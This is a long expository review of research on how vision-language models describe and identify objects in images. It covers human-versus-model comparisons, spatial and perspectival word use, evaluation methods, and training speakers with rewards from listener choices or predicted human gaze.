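Models have particular trouble with location terms, which people use often. Junker and colleagues gave models the dialogues from two games in which a person had to pick one of three items. When the items were plain colour patches, the best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, chose correctly 87.5% of the time, close to the human players' 90.0%. When the items were three-by-three grids of colours, it chose correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the human players. No other model exceeded 46% on the grids, and guessing would give 33%.

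A model standing in for the human listener could misread a good description such as "cup to the right of the left plate". Junker and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to answer with whichever position word appeared in the dialogue. In one grid game, the speaker wrote that "the right bottom" was a bright purplish blue, meaning a cell inside the left-hand grid, and all eight models in the published comparison chose the right-hand grid. Some of the gap between the models and the human players arose because only the humans could ask questions. The study covered only models with downloadable weights.

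Conversation is even harder for models to interpret. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* tested seven models on transcripts of the spoken basket dialogues and of similar ones about dogs. The models had to pick the same ten pictures as the human matcher from a set of 13. The human matchers had got every picture right. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures, and the open models never passed 43%. Reading earlier rounds of the same conversation didn't reliably help.

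A perfect score is too high a standard for an overhearer, who can't ask what "the scary one" means. The researchers didn't test human overhearers, but they cite a 1989 experiment in which overhearers got about 80% right in the first round and 90% by the fourth. The models did better when they saw one object's description at a time. GPT-4o gained 16 points on the dogs and four on the baskets, though the smaller gain could be chance. This is mildly encouraging for RefOI, where each description stands alone.

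However, a machine listener's score can change when the pictures are rearranged. Over 30 arrangements, the middle half of GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for the same conversation typically spanned about 20 points, or two pictures out of ten. A single run of a machine listener is therefore weak evidence about any one description.

Even a model that got everything right on these tests might judge speakers badly, because a judge also has to recognise when a description fits two objects or none. The descriptions in Ref-Adv all fit exactly one object, as do most in the older benchmarks. *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) criticises current benchmarks for assuming a unique match, and its own benchmark, OpenRef, includes some descriptions with several targets and some with none.

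### What a sound score should report

The simplest fix is to have the machine listener draw a box around every object that fits the description, and to count a success only if it draws a single box, on the target. This is close to Dale and Reiter's definition of a distinguishing description, and it removes most of the reward for guessing. The listener should be a different model from the speaker, and should first be tested on a benchmark such as OpenRef to check that it can return two boxes when two objects fit the description and none when nothing does.

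A success rate from an automated listener means little unless readers also know the same listener's rate for human descriptions and its rate when every description is just "the one". If those are 65% and 35%, a model that scores 50% is halfway between giving no useful information and doing as well as people. Readers also need separate figures for same-class images and for each kind of failure, because a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

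Description length should be reported separately from accuracy. Wright and Suhr combine the two into one distance from human performance, where lower is better. With human listeners, a speaker that succeeded 75.5% of the time in 4.0 words scored 0.99, and one that succeeded 86.0% of the time in 18.1 words scored 1.29. Someone directing a surgeon's hand to the right instrument would prefer the second speaker for its higher accuracy, which the combined score doesn't show.

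Some human clicks are still needed to check the machine, but far fewer than 27,000. With 200 descriptions, the standard error of a success rate is at most 3.5 points, small enough to detect a gap like the 44 points between GPT-4o and people in same-class images. Wright and Suhr paid participants $2 for a session of up to 40 descriptions, including five attention checks, plus a possible 50-cent bonus. At that price, three listeners for each of 200 descriptions would cost about $45, before recruitment fees and replacements for careless participants.

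## Why might models choose different words?

People who saw the tray of cupcakes mostly said where the target was, while most of the models described only its frosting and decorations. At least five causes could produce this difference, and several may act together.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grasp of spatial words | Models misread the location phrases that they seldom write | Direct tests of understanding |
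| Trouble with point of view | Models make more errors when speaker and listener see the scene differently | Direct tests, but with words such as "mine" and "this one" |
| Habits learned in training | Models list true details whether or not a distractor shares them | Conjecture |
| The red box around the target | Models mention the box or give positions inside it | Visible in the answers, though its effect on other words is conjecture |
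| Limits of perception | Models miss small differences or get them wrong | Direct tests of perception, but not of word choice |

None of the direct tests measures the wording of free descriptions, so they can more easily provide evidence against a cause than confirm it.

### Do models understand the location phrases they seldom write?

A model that understands "left" poorly should misinterpret the word as well as avoid it. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi, 2025) tested models' understanding on 12,586 descriptions from CopsRef, a dataset of photographs with long, mostly spatial descriptions such as "the sandy shore that is near the murky water". The models had to draw a box around the described object, and the test used the same overlap rule as RefOI's machine listener.

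The table gives accuracy for four of the five models. Every row except the first covers descriptions with a single spatial relation.

| Kind of description | Number | Grounding DINO | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial relation | 1,202 | 73.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 41.1% |
| Position in the image ("on the left") | 56 | 82.1% | 80.7% | 44.6% | 47.4% |
| Nearness ("close to") | 217 | 80.7% | 71.9% | 46.8% | 45.2% |
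| Contact or containment ("in", "on") | 1,054 | 83.0% | 72.9% | 48.5% | 59.9% |
| Side of a landmark ("to the left of", "behind") | 2,361 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 36.2% | 34.6% |
| Path or direction ("across", "around") | 29 | 65.5% | 70.7% | 27.6% | 41.4% |

All four models did better with phrases like "on the left" than with descriptions that gave no location. So did the fifth, MGA-Net, a network designed for this task, which scored 70.2% with such phrases and 62.4% without a location. Only 56 descriptions used these phrases, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the phrases are especially hard for models. Trouble understanding spatial words therefore probably doesn't explain why a model would leave "upper left" out of a description of a cupcake.

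The models had more trouble with landmarks. Three of those in the table were 5 to 7 points less accurate with phrases such as "to the left of the phone" than with descriptions that had no relation. That may be because the photographs were harder. Tumu and colleagues also ran OWL-ViT, an object detector that received only the target's name, so the wording of the relation couldn't affect it. Its accuracy still fell from 67.8% for descriptions without a relation to 60.5% for those with one. Qwen2.5-VL was 5 points more accurate when the description included a relation, so it evidently made some use of the spatial words.

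Some models did worse with longer chains of relations. DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny fell from 42.5% with one relation to 11.1% with three, and LLaVA fell from 40.3% to 30.2%. But people rarely need three relations to identify an object such as a cupcake, so this weakness has little bearing on the short phrases they use in RefOI.

The low scores for LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny shouldn't count as evidence about spatial words, because a model can interpret "on the left" correctly and still draw its box badly. Over the whole test, the two models scored 35.0% and 30.1% with the full description, well below the 56.3% that OWL-ViT scored with only a name. Tumu and colleagues suggest this is partly because the two models lack a component built for predicting boxes.

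The test also has two gaps. Nobody gave the same descriptions to people, so we can't tell how far the models fell short of human understanding. The categories also don't include counting, which people used for most of the biscuit descriptions. InternLM-XComposer2 seems to have miscounted the biscuits, so poor counting could explain some false location terms even if "left" and "right" cause no difficulty.

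We could learn more by testing the same model as both speaker and listener. If a model describes only the frosting on a cake but reliably finds that cake from "the upper left yellow cake", a failure to understand the location phrase can't be why it wrote something else. Wright and Suhr's results suggest that Qwen2.5-VL-7B understands such phrases, since it found most of RefOI's same-class targets from human descriptions, many of which rely on location. But they used it only as a listener, so we don't know how it would have described those targets.

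### Whose left, and whose "this one"?

A speaker can understand spatial words and still use them badly, because the right word depends on who is speaking and where they are. Dong, Luo and colleagues tested this with possessives ("mine", "yours") and demonstratives ("this one", "that one") in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2026). A different team built *Ref-Adv*.

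The scene shows a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it. One of them is the speaker, and one is looking at the object he or she prefers. The participant picks the speaker's message from four options. In the demonstrative task, if the girl is speaking and the boy is looking at an object near her, the right answer is "You prefer this one". In the possessive task, an object belongs to whoever is nearer to it. A third task requires only the object's name.

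Dong and colleagues gave each task to 120 people and to seven models: GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout, Gemma-3 and two sizes each of InternVL2.5 and Ovis2. People chose correctly 99.8% of the time with names, 93.4% with possessives and 83.0% with demonstratives. Most models came close to people on names. The best model scored 85.7% on possessives (Llama-4-Scout) and 70.2% on demonstratives (GPT-4o). The four smallest models scored near 25% on demonstratives, the rate expected from guessing.

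People and models didn't see the same material. People saw a speech bubble over the speaker and a line from a character's eyes to the preferred object. The models got a picture with a green square around that object, and a text that stated who was speaking, who was looking, and who owned the object or was close to it. The researchers made this change because the models named the target correctly only 38% to 56% of the time on the human version. The models named it correctly at least 96% of the time on the version made for them.

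The change probably helped the models, because the text contained nearly everything needed to choose an answer. But it also replaced a visual task with one of tracking roles in a paragraph. The 13-point gap between people and GPT-4o on demonstratives is therefore only a rough comparison.

Dong and colleagues attribute the difficulty with demonstratives partly to weak spatial reasoning. One of their checks makes this doubtful, at least for a scene this simple. When asked whether the object was close to them as the speaker, the models answered correctly 91% to 100% of the time. They could say that the object was near and still choose "that one". The models seem to have trouble choosing the right word for a position they have correctly identified.

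Results from prompting point to the same step. When the instructions told the three strongest models to consider who was speaking, who had the preference and who owned the object, their scores on possessives approached the human level. With similar hints about distance, their scores on demonstratives stayed far below the human level, and most of the improvement was in choosing between "I" and "you".

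*Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) also studied "this" and "that", but looked only at distance. (A deictic expression is one whose meaning depends on the situation in which someone says it.) The study used 60 computer-generated pictures of a disk on a long desk, 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres away. Four open models filled in a phrase such as "this red circle" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which people sat at a real desk and pointed at a disk.

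Distance changed people's choice of demonstrative much more than the models'. Japanese has three demonstratives, and people's most frequent choice moved from *kono* to *sono* to *ano* as the disk got farther away. Each model's most frequent choice stayed the same at all three distances. In English, Qwen3-VL 8B came fairly close to people's proportions, but the other three models matched them less well than a coin toss between "this" and "that" would have.

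These results are weak evidence about point of view. Watanabe and colleagues used one prompt and could analyse only the pictures in which a model named the colour and shape correctly. For Gemma 3 4B in Japanese and Chinese, that was as few as 12 of 60. Using pictures is also a problem, because someone at a desk can reach one disk and not another, but someone looking at a photograph can't reach either and might reasonably call anything in it "this".

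Neither study explains the cupcakes very well, because RefOI's speakers and listeners share the same view. If point of view were the main obstacle, models should use location terms freely in RefOI and have difficulty only when the listener stands elsewhere, as in Tang and colleagues' scenes. Instead, the models mostly left out useful location terms in RefOI.

### Habits from captions and feedback

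VLMs learn from large numbers of pictures paired with text. Much of that text describes a picture without having to help a listener choose between two similar objects, such as two yellow cakes. The training data for a model that learned mainly from captions would therefore include many examples that mention yellow frosting, but few that specify which yellow cake is on the left.

The printed RefOI answers fit this account in one respect. Spatial phrases in captions usually describe the setting, and models used them the same way when they mentioned the cooling rack or the other vehicles in the street. CogVLM-Grounding's short answers also suggest that training affects length, but the model differs from the others in many ways, so training may not be the cause.

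MiniCPM's wordiness may have a different source. Its developers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that another model rates highly. Ma and colleagues suggest that this feedback may not capture the finer points of how people communicate, but they did not test the idea, which would have required a version of MiniCPM trained without the feedback.

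Their own figures give little support to the idea that such feedback explains the wordiness. InternLM-XComposer2 had none, yet its share of unneeded words was about the same as MiniCPM's under the default instruction and higher under the brief one. Feedback may have made MiniCPM wordier than it would have been, but a model can evidently become just as wordy without it.

Feedback could, however, reward descriptions that are true but don't identify the object. The method that Ma and colleagues cite for MiniCPM is meant to improve trustworthiness. A rater who checks only for truth would accept "a cupcake with yellow frosting" even when two cakes have yellow frosting. In Grice's terms, that rater enforces the maxim of Quality but not the maxim of Quantity.

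To separate the two ideas, researchers could compare one model's descriptions before and after feedback, using the same photographs and instructions. If the model already gave long lists of features before feedback, feedback didn't create them. To test for a captioning habit, researchers could digitally remove the other cakes from the tray. A model that was only captioning would describe the target the same way with or without the other cakes, while a model that was comparing objects could just say "the cupcake" once they were removed.

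GPT-4o probably does more than caption images. In the experiment by McGee and colleagues, it used size words far more often when the listener needed them. Captions might still explain why it tends to mention colours and decorations that the listener doesn't need.

### The box that only the speaker sees

The red box is a landmark that only the speaker can see. LLaVA-13B gave the cupcake's position inside the box, GPT-4o wrote that part of the taxi's front was "visible within the red box", and another printed answer described a black dog as being in the centre of the box. Such phrases would be useless even to a listener who could see the box, because the box already marks the target.

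Much of this looks like repetition of the instruction. In nine of the ten default versions of the instruction, the target is the object "in the red box", and in the other it is the object "inside the red box". For the taxi, most of the models that mentioned the object began with "The object inside the red box". MiniCPM's answer continues with "To locate this particular item", which is close to the rest of the "inside" version. InternLM-XComposer2 called the cupcake "the red-boxed object", a term that appears only in the brief versions of the instruction.

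The instruction may have influenced more than the opening words. In MiniCPM's answer about the cupcake, the cake "stands out" because of its colours and decoration, which echoes the one default version of the instruction that asks for features. Ma and colleagues don't say which version produced which answer, but if it was that one, MiniCPM listed features because the instruction asked for them.

The box alone can't explain the difference between people and models, because the human annotators saw a box too. None of the human descriptions that Ma and colleagues print mentions the box. But only the annotators knew what the listener would see.

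The box may also discourage useful location terms, but this is less clear. The phrase "in the red box" might take the place of a location, so that the model goes straight on to describe the object's appearance. This would explain why so many answers mention the box first and then the frosting. But CogVLM-Grounding had no red box on its images, and its three printed answers contain no location either. So removing the box may not be enough to make a model mention location, although CogVLM-Grounding is an imperfect test because it was trained differently.

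A better test would keep the model and the photograph the same and change only the marking, for instance from a box to a coloured mask or a set of coordinates. A second test could keep the box but tell the model that the listener can't see the box. If phrases like "upper left" then became common, the models would already have been able to describe location and lacked only that fact about the listener.

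### What can the models see?

Current models see much better than the ones in RefOI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve colours, the positions of objects, and arrows or circles drawn on an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

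They were less dependable over many tries. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each, and the five best models averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

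People make mistakes on such questions too. On the 136 original questions used to make the variants, a single person was right 90.8% of the time. The comparison with the models is inexact because they also answered the variants. The choice of questions also affected both human and model scores, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people had answered correctly and at least one earlier model had got wrong. Still, it is hard to argue that the best current models generally see simple pictures worse than one person working alone.

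Another recent test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), is less favourable. It uses 2,876 short-answer questions on visual tasks that people find easy, and it reports consistent weaknesses in models. Crowded photographs may be harder than either test, especially when the target is small.

Poor perception would explain why models give false details better than it explains why they prefer visual features to location. A speaker with blurred vision could still see that a cake was at the upper left but would struggle to see the green leaves on its frosting, and so should rely more on location. The models in RefOI did the reverse when they described the eyes on a biscuit or tried to read a number on a distant taxi without saying where in the image the object was.

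Perception could still cause ambiguity if a model overlooks the second yellow cake, because "the yellow cake" would then seem sufficient without a location. People make the same mistake, as speakers did when they missed an identical shape in Elsner and colleagues' grids. People can correct it by looking again, but a model that reasons for longer may keep working from the same mistaken impression of the picture. This may be why step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o's descriptions in RefOI less ambiguous without reducing the number of wrong clicks.

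To check whether a model missed something in the photograph, researchers could ask it separately how many yellow cakes there are, where each one is, and which one has the box around it. If the model answers all of these correctly but still writes "a cupcake with yellow frosting", it had enough information to write a more specific description. If it counts only one yellow cake, its description was sensible given what it had detected.

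## Can training make models refer more as people do?

Training a model on captions does little to discourage ambiguous descriptions. A game in which the model describes an object to a listener can discourage them, if the training rewards the model only when the listener picks the right object. This method doesn't require people to write descriptions for the model to copy.

### Learning from a listener's choice

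In *CoGen* (Gul and Artzi, 2024), a model played thousands of these games with online workers, using tangrams as the pictures, over four rounds with training between rounds. The model was the speaker in some games and the listener in others, and each success in one role also became a training example for the other. If a worker picked image C after reading "man raising foot", the model could learn both to say that phrase for image C and to pick image C when someone else said it.

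The two roles also worked together during play. In an example on Gul and Artzi's poster, the model has to find "the swimming swan". As a listener, it gives image D a probability of 0.35 and the correct image, A, only 0.25. As a speaker, it would use that phrase for A with probability 0.45 and for D with probability 0.25. Multiplying the two gives 0.1125 for A and 0.0875 for D, so the combined model picks A. (The real system also weights the two roles.)

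Accuracy rose by up to 26 points over the rounds, and the model's language became more like people's. But each tangram was a separate picture, so the game couldn't show whether a model would learn to say "upper left".

Tang and colleagues used a game in which speakers had to say where the target was, because each scene contained three balls that looked identical to the listener. They took 200 descriptions from LLaVA-1.5, showed each one to three people, and trained the model on the 600 choices. Their best method also used listeners' mistakes. If a listener picked the wrong ball, the description presumably fitted that ball better than the target. The training therefore made the model more likely to use the description for the ball the listener picked and less likely to use it for the target.

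| Speaker | Listeners found the target | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untrained | 58.9% | 61.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, trained on listeners' choices | 69.3% | 15.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, trained to imitate people | 68.2% | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 78.9 |
| People | 90.6% | 15.8 |

Training closed about a third of the gap between LLaVA and people, and the descriptions shrank to human length although the reward didn't depend on length. Tang and colleagues tried three other ways of learning from the same 600 choices, but the descriptions stayed longer, averaging between 54 and 58 tokens. Two of these methods also used the mistakes, so learning from mistakes alone can't explain the shortening.

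The trained model also described the target's position relative to the listener in 20.6% of the analysed descriptions, up from 3.2%. The share of ambiguous descriptions fell only from 43.6% to 36.0%.

### Predicting where a listener looks

A listener's choice of object shows whether a description worked as a whole, but not which words helped. Eye movements can show which words helped, because people start searching while they are still listening. The visual-search account of why people add colour words is based on this early searching, and *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* bases a training method on it.

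Wright and Suhr used existing eye-tracking data from people listening to RefCOCO descriptions. The training set contains 16,982 recordings for 1,799 descriptions. They matched each word to the last place the listener looked before the next word began, allowing 0.2 seconds for the listener to process the sound. They then trained a copy of Molmo-7B to predict, from the photograph and the words so far, where a listener would look next.

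For descriptions outside the training set, the predicted gaze path ended inside the target's box 84.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an earlier gaze predictor. But every recording came from a listener who had found the target, so the predictor had no examples of how people look around when they can't find the target from a description.

A second copy of Molmo-7B acted as the speaker and described boxed objects in COCO photographs. The predictor simulated a listener's gaze, and the speaker's reward depended on where the simulated listener looked. Each simulated gaze started at a random point outside the box.

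### Four ways to reward a word

Wright and Suhr compared four rewards:

- Last look: every word earns 1 if the listener's final look lands in the target's box.
- Any look: every word earns 1 if at least one look lands in the box.
- First hit: each word up to the first look in the box earns 1, and so does the marker that ends the description. Any words in between earn nothing.
- Distance: each word earns a reward for how much closer it brings the listener's gaze to the box.

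For the distance reward, let $d_t$ be the distance from the look that follows word $t$ to the nearest point of the box, and $d_0$ the distance at the start. The reward for word $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0}$$

Suppose the speaker says "upper left yellow cake" and the listener's gaze starts 400 pixels from the target.

| Word | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
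| upper | 400 | 250 | 150 / 400 = 0.375 |
| left | 250 | 100 | 150 / 400 = 0.375 |
| yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 / 400 = 0.25 |
| cake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 1 because the gaze has covered the whole distance. Suppose the speaker instead says "yellow cake, upper left", and "yellow" draws the gaze to a different yellow cake, 500 pixels from the target. The reward for "yellow" is (400 − 500) / 400 = −0.25. If "cake" leaves the gaze where it is, its reward is 0. If "upper" then brings the gaze to 200 pixels from the target and "left" brings it to the target, their rewards are 0.75 and 0.5. The total is again 1, but the training rewards each word separately, so it discourages starting with "yellow" in this picture.

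The first two rewards are less selective. When a description succeeds, "sprinkles" earns as much as "left", even if the listener found the cake before hearing about the sprinkles. Under the distance reward, a word that doesn't move the gaze earns nothing. (These are the values before Wright and Suhr rescaled the rewards in each batch to run from −1 to 1.)

The training also penalised the speaker for drifting too far from the original Molmo. Without that penalty, training with the first-hit reward shrank descriptions to one or two tokens.

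For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained other speakers with an ordinary Molmo as the listener. In the success-only version, this listener pointed at an object once, after the whole description. In other versions it pointed after every word, which let the researchers use the same kinds of reward without predicting human gaze.

### Results with human listeners

The listening test used 200 photographs from each of four sets: people in RefCOCO, other objects in RefCOCO, RefOI's same-class images, and RefOI's images with only one object of the target's class. A web browser read each description aloud, and three participants clicked on what they thought it described. A description succeeded if at least two of them clicked inside the target's box. Unlike RefOI's listeners, participants had to guess when unsure, so some ambiguous descriptions must have succeeded by luck.

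Wright and Suhr trained each version three times and averaged the results.

| Speaker | Found the target | Words | Seconds to target | Found the target, same-class images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, untrained | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.22 | 62.8% |
| Gaze, distance reward | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.13 | 64.3% |
| Gaze, any-look reward | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.04 | 65.8% |
| Success-only reward | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.79 | 74.7% |
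| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.87 | 84.8% |

Training with the distance reward shortened the speaker's descriptions by nearly three quarters, to 4.0 words, and left accuracy unchanged. Training with the any-look reward shortened them less but raised accuracy by about five points, to 80.0%. The paper's abstract reports the 4.0 words and the 80.0% in the same sentence, although they come from different speakers.

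Neither gaze-trained speaker improved much at describing an object among similar ones. Their gains of 1.5 and 3 points in same-class images could be due to chance, since there were only 200 photographs. Most of the any-look speaker's overall gain came from RefCOCO objects that weren't people, where its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 77.3%. The distance-rewarded speaker did worse than untrained Molmo at describing people (79.8% against 84.2%).

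The success-only speaker gained 12 points in same-class images, about half the gap between untrained Molmo and people. It is clearly the best of these models for a listener who mainly cares about picking the right object, despite its 18-word descriptions.

Short descriptions have faster times partly because they take less time to play. Untrained Molmo's descriptions were 11.4 words longer than the distance-rewarded speaker's, which would add 3.8 seconds at 180 words a minute. That is more than the 3.1-second difference between their times, so the times don't show that the remaining words were easier to follow. Listeners also clicked before the speech had ended for 41% of the longer, success-only descriptions, compared with 6% of the distance-rewarded ones.

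The comparison with people is more informative because the descriptions are similar in length. Human descriptions were only 0.6 words shorter than the distance-rewarded ones, or about 0.2 seconds of speech, but listeners found the target 1.3 seconds sooner with the human ones.

### More location terms, and more ambiguity

By keyword count, the distance-rewarded speaker was the only model that came to use mostly location terms, as people did. For the bowl of sauce that untrained Molmo described in detail, the trained speaker said just "Bottom-left". It didn't always use location, though, and said "Man in pink shirt" for the man whom a person had called "pink shirt".

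The preference for location seems to have depended on the predicted gaze. When Wright and Suhr used the distance reward with the pointing Molmo instead of the gaze predictor, the descriptions were almost as short (4.4 words) and almost as successful (73.9%), but didn't rely mostly on location. This suggests that the brevity came largely from the reward.

The 1.6-point difference in accuracy between these two speakers is weak evidence for gaze. The speaker trained with the pointing Molmo had learned to insert double spaces in about half of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word, and this affected how the browser pronounced the descriptions. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the machine listener more chances to find the target.

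With the any-look reward, the choice of listener made a much bigger difference to length. The speaker trained with the pointing Molmo averaged 24.4 words, and the one trained with predicted gaze averaged 9.5, possibly because the gaze predictor had learned from short human descriptions and worked better with them. To test this, Wright and Suhr trained another predictor on the same recordings to output only the listener's final look. The speaker trained with that predictor used about 21 words, so the short training examples alone can't explain the shorter descriptions.

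One of the researchers also marked the unnecessary words in a sample of 50 descriptions and judged whether each description was ambiguous. The next table compares the average number of unnecessary words with the average length of each speaker's descriptions in the listening test.

| Speaker | Unnecessary words | Average length | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, untrained | 13.35 | 15.4 | 87% |
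| Success-only reward | 15.01 | 18.1 | 83% |
| Gaze, any-look reward | 7.85 | 9.5 | 83% |
| Gaze, distance reward | 3.26 | 4.0 | 82% |

Gaze training cut the number of unnecessary words but hardly changed their share of all words. If the training had removed mainly unnecessary words, that share should have fallen steeply. The shares are rough because the 50 descriptions may have differed in length from the rest. The distance-rewarded speaker also produced more ambiguous descriptions, so some of the words it lost had helped identify the object. GPT-4o had the same problem in RefOI when told to be brief.

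With a machine listener, the first-hit reward did best of the gaze rewards on a combined measure of accuracy and length, but people found only 73.3% of the targets described by the speaker trained with it. Wright and Suhr suspect that it often rewarded accidental looks. After the simulated gaze first entered the target's box, it stayed there only 37% of the time, so the speaker could be rewarded for a phrase that led the listener past the object.

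### Is it easier to copy people?

Wright and Suhr tried two simpler alternatives, a small penalty for each token and direct imitation of human descriptions, but tested them only with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the listener.

| How Molmo was trained | Machine listener found the target | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.65% | 16.35 |
| Gaze, distance reward | 51.36% | 4.88 |
| Gaze, any-look reward | 51.78% | 8.87 |
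| Gaze, first-hit reward | 54.20% | 5.15 |
| Gaze, last-look reward | 54.25% | 11.90 |
| Success-only reward with a length penalty | 61.08% | 9.50 |
| Imitation, 1% of RefCOCO's validation descriptions | 60.27% | 3.28 |
| Imitation, all of them | 64.44% | 3.34 |
| (Human descriptions) | 88.98% | 3.52 |

The length penalty halved the length of the success-only speaker's descriptions and lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Imitation achieved even better accuracy for the length of its descriptions. Imitation training on only 1% of the validation set, or about 88 of its roughly 8,800 examples, gave higher accuracy and shorter descriptions than any of the gaze rewards. Further training with gaze rewards lowered the imitating speaker's accuracy to 55.21% with the distance reward and 59.54% with a hit-based one.

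Gaze training also requires human descriptions. The predictor learned from 1,799 of them and from eye-tracking recordings, which are much harder to collect than text.

Testing with a machine listener may overstate the benefit of imitation, because half of the test sets come from RefCOCO and a listener used to its clipped style may do better with speakers that copy it. Such tests have also overstated the gap between people and models in some cases and understated it in others, so the imitating speaker still needs to be tested with human listeners. Encouragingly, human listeners in Tang and colleagues' study did almost as well with an imitating speaker as with one trained on listeners' choices.

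Training a model to imitate people's descriptions gets the length about right but not the content. The fully trained model used slightly fewer words than people, but the same listener identified its targets 25 percentage points less often than people's. Training on a hundred times as many examples raised the listener's success rate by only four points. The style of "man on left" seems easy to copy, but it is presumably harder to recognize when the phrase could describe two men.

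A single training signal can also reward both accuracy and brevity. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained speaker models for a game in which a listener repeatedly picks one of four similar pictures. For each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions, and a simulated listener guessed from each one. The training favoured the shortest successful description over every longer one and every failure. This avoids having to set in advance how much accuracy to trade for brevity.

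In games with human listeners and photographs, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game, while its success rate rose by about 15%. Training had to reward both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during the game. A speaker trained only for brevity did barely better than chance with a machine listener.

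These reductions depend on repetition, but a RefOI listener gets only one description. The speaker in the picture game also had to tell whole photographs apart, so most of the location terms that help identify one cake on a tray were not useful there.

### Do the gains carry over to other models?

Wright and Suhr repeated some of their training with LLaVA-1.5-7B and PaliGemma-3B as the speakers. The table gives the machine listener's accuracy, with the average number of words in brackets.

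| Speaker | Untrained | Gaze, distance reward | Gaze, any-look reward | Success-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 45.65% (16.4) | 51.36% (4.9) | 51.78% (8.9) | 61.94% (19.7) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.32% (6.2) | 20.51% (3.2) | 39.48% (3.0) | 53.03% (12.1) |
| PaliGemma-3B | 31.80% (3.1) | 29.38% (0.9) | 35.11% (8.0) | 42.92% (1.6) |

The distance reward made Molmo's descriptions most like people's, but it made the other two models less accurate. PaliGemma averaged 0.9 words, so some of its answers were empty. The any-look reward helped all three models, and the success-only reward helped them more.

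Wright and Suhr trained PaliGemma and LLaVA with the settings they had chosen for Molmo, and they attribute the poor results partly to this. Better settings might well make the distance reward work. PaliGemma and LLaVA also wrote much shorter descriptions than Molmo before training, so they had fewer unnecessary words to cut. For now, the evidence that gaze training leads to human-like use of location comes from one model.

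### A model as its own listener

Other training work from 2026 still rewards the listener's success, but uses the same model as both speaker and listener. In *Actor as Its Own Critic* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote six descriptions of a marked region and then tried six times to find the region from each one. A description's reward was the average overlap between the original region and the regions the model found. The training used about 20,000 images with outlined objects, but no human descriptions of those objects.

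The method made a 4-billion-parameter model better at describing regions and finding them. Its score on DLC-Bench, a test of detailed descriptions, rose from 61.9 to 67.7. But its descriptions didn't become more like the short phrases people use. In one printed example, the original model described a bird in 31 words. The trained model used 62, covering the bird's feathers, beak, eye, legs and tail without saying where in the picture it was. Testing for detail encourages long descriptions, so the example doesn't show what the model would write for a listener in a hurry.

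Zhang and colleagues report that training raised the model's score on questions about colour by 4.3 points and lowered its score on questions about position by 3.2. They explain that finding a region again depends more on attributes than on spatial relations, so the reward favours attributes. The evidence that training discourages location terms is thin, though such an effect would be a serious drawback for anyone who wants more of them. The position scores match 49 and 47 correct answers out of 64, a difference of two questions, and answering questions about position isn't the same as mentioning it in a description.

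The descriptions weren't tested with human listeners. A model that identifies objects from its own descriptions may rely on details that a person wouldn't notice, or may pick the most prominent object regardless of the description.

A follow-up, *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026), applies the method to video, where the distractors are similar events at other times. If someone opens a door three times, "a person opens the door" fits all three moments, and the model can't reliably find the right one again. The reward therefore favours details such as what happened just before. The easiest way to identify a moment would be to copy its timestamp, so the training penalises timestamps in descriptions and removes them before the model searches for the moment. On the team's own test of whether descriptions contain such details, judged by a language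 model, the score rose from 14.8% to 33.3%.
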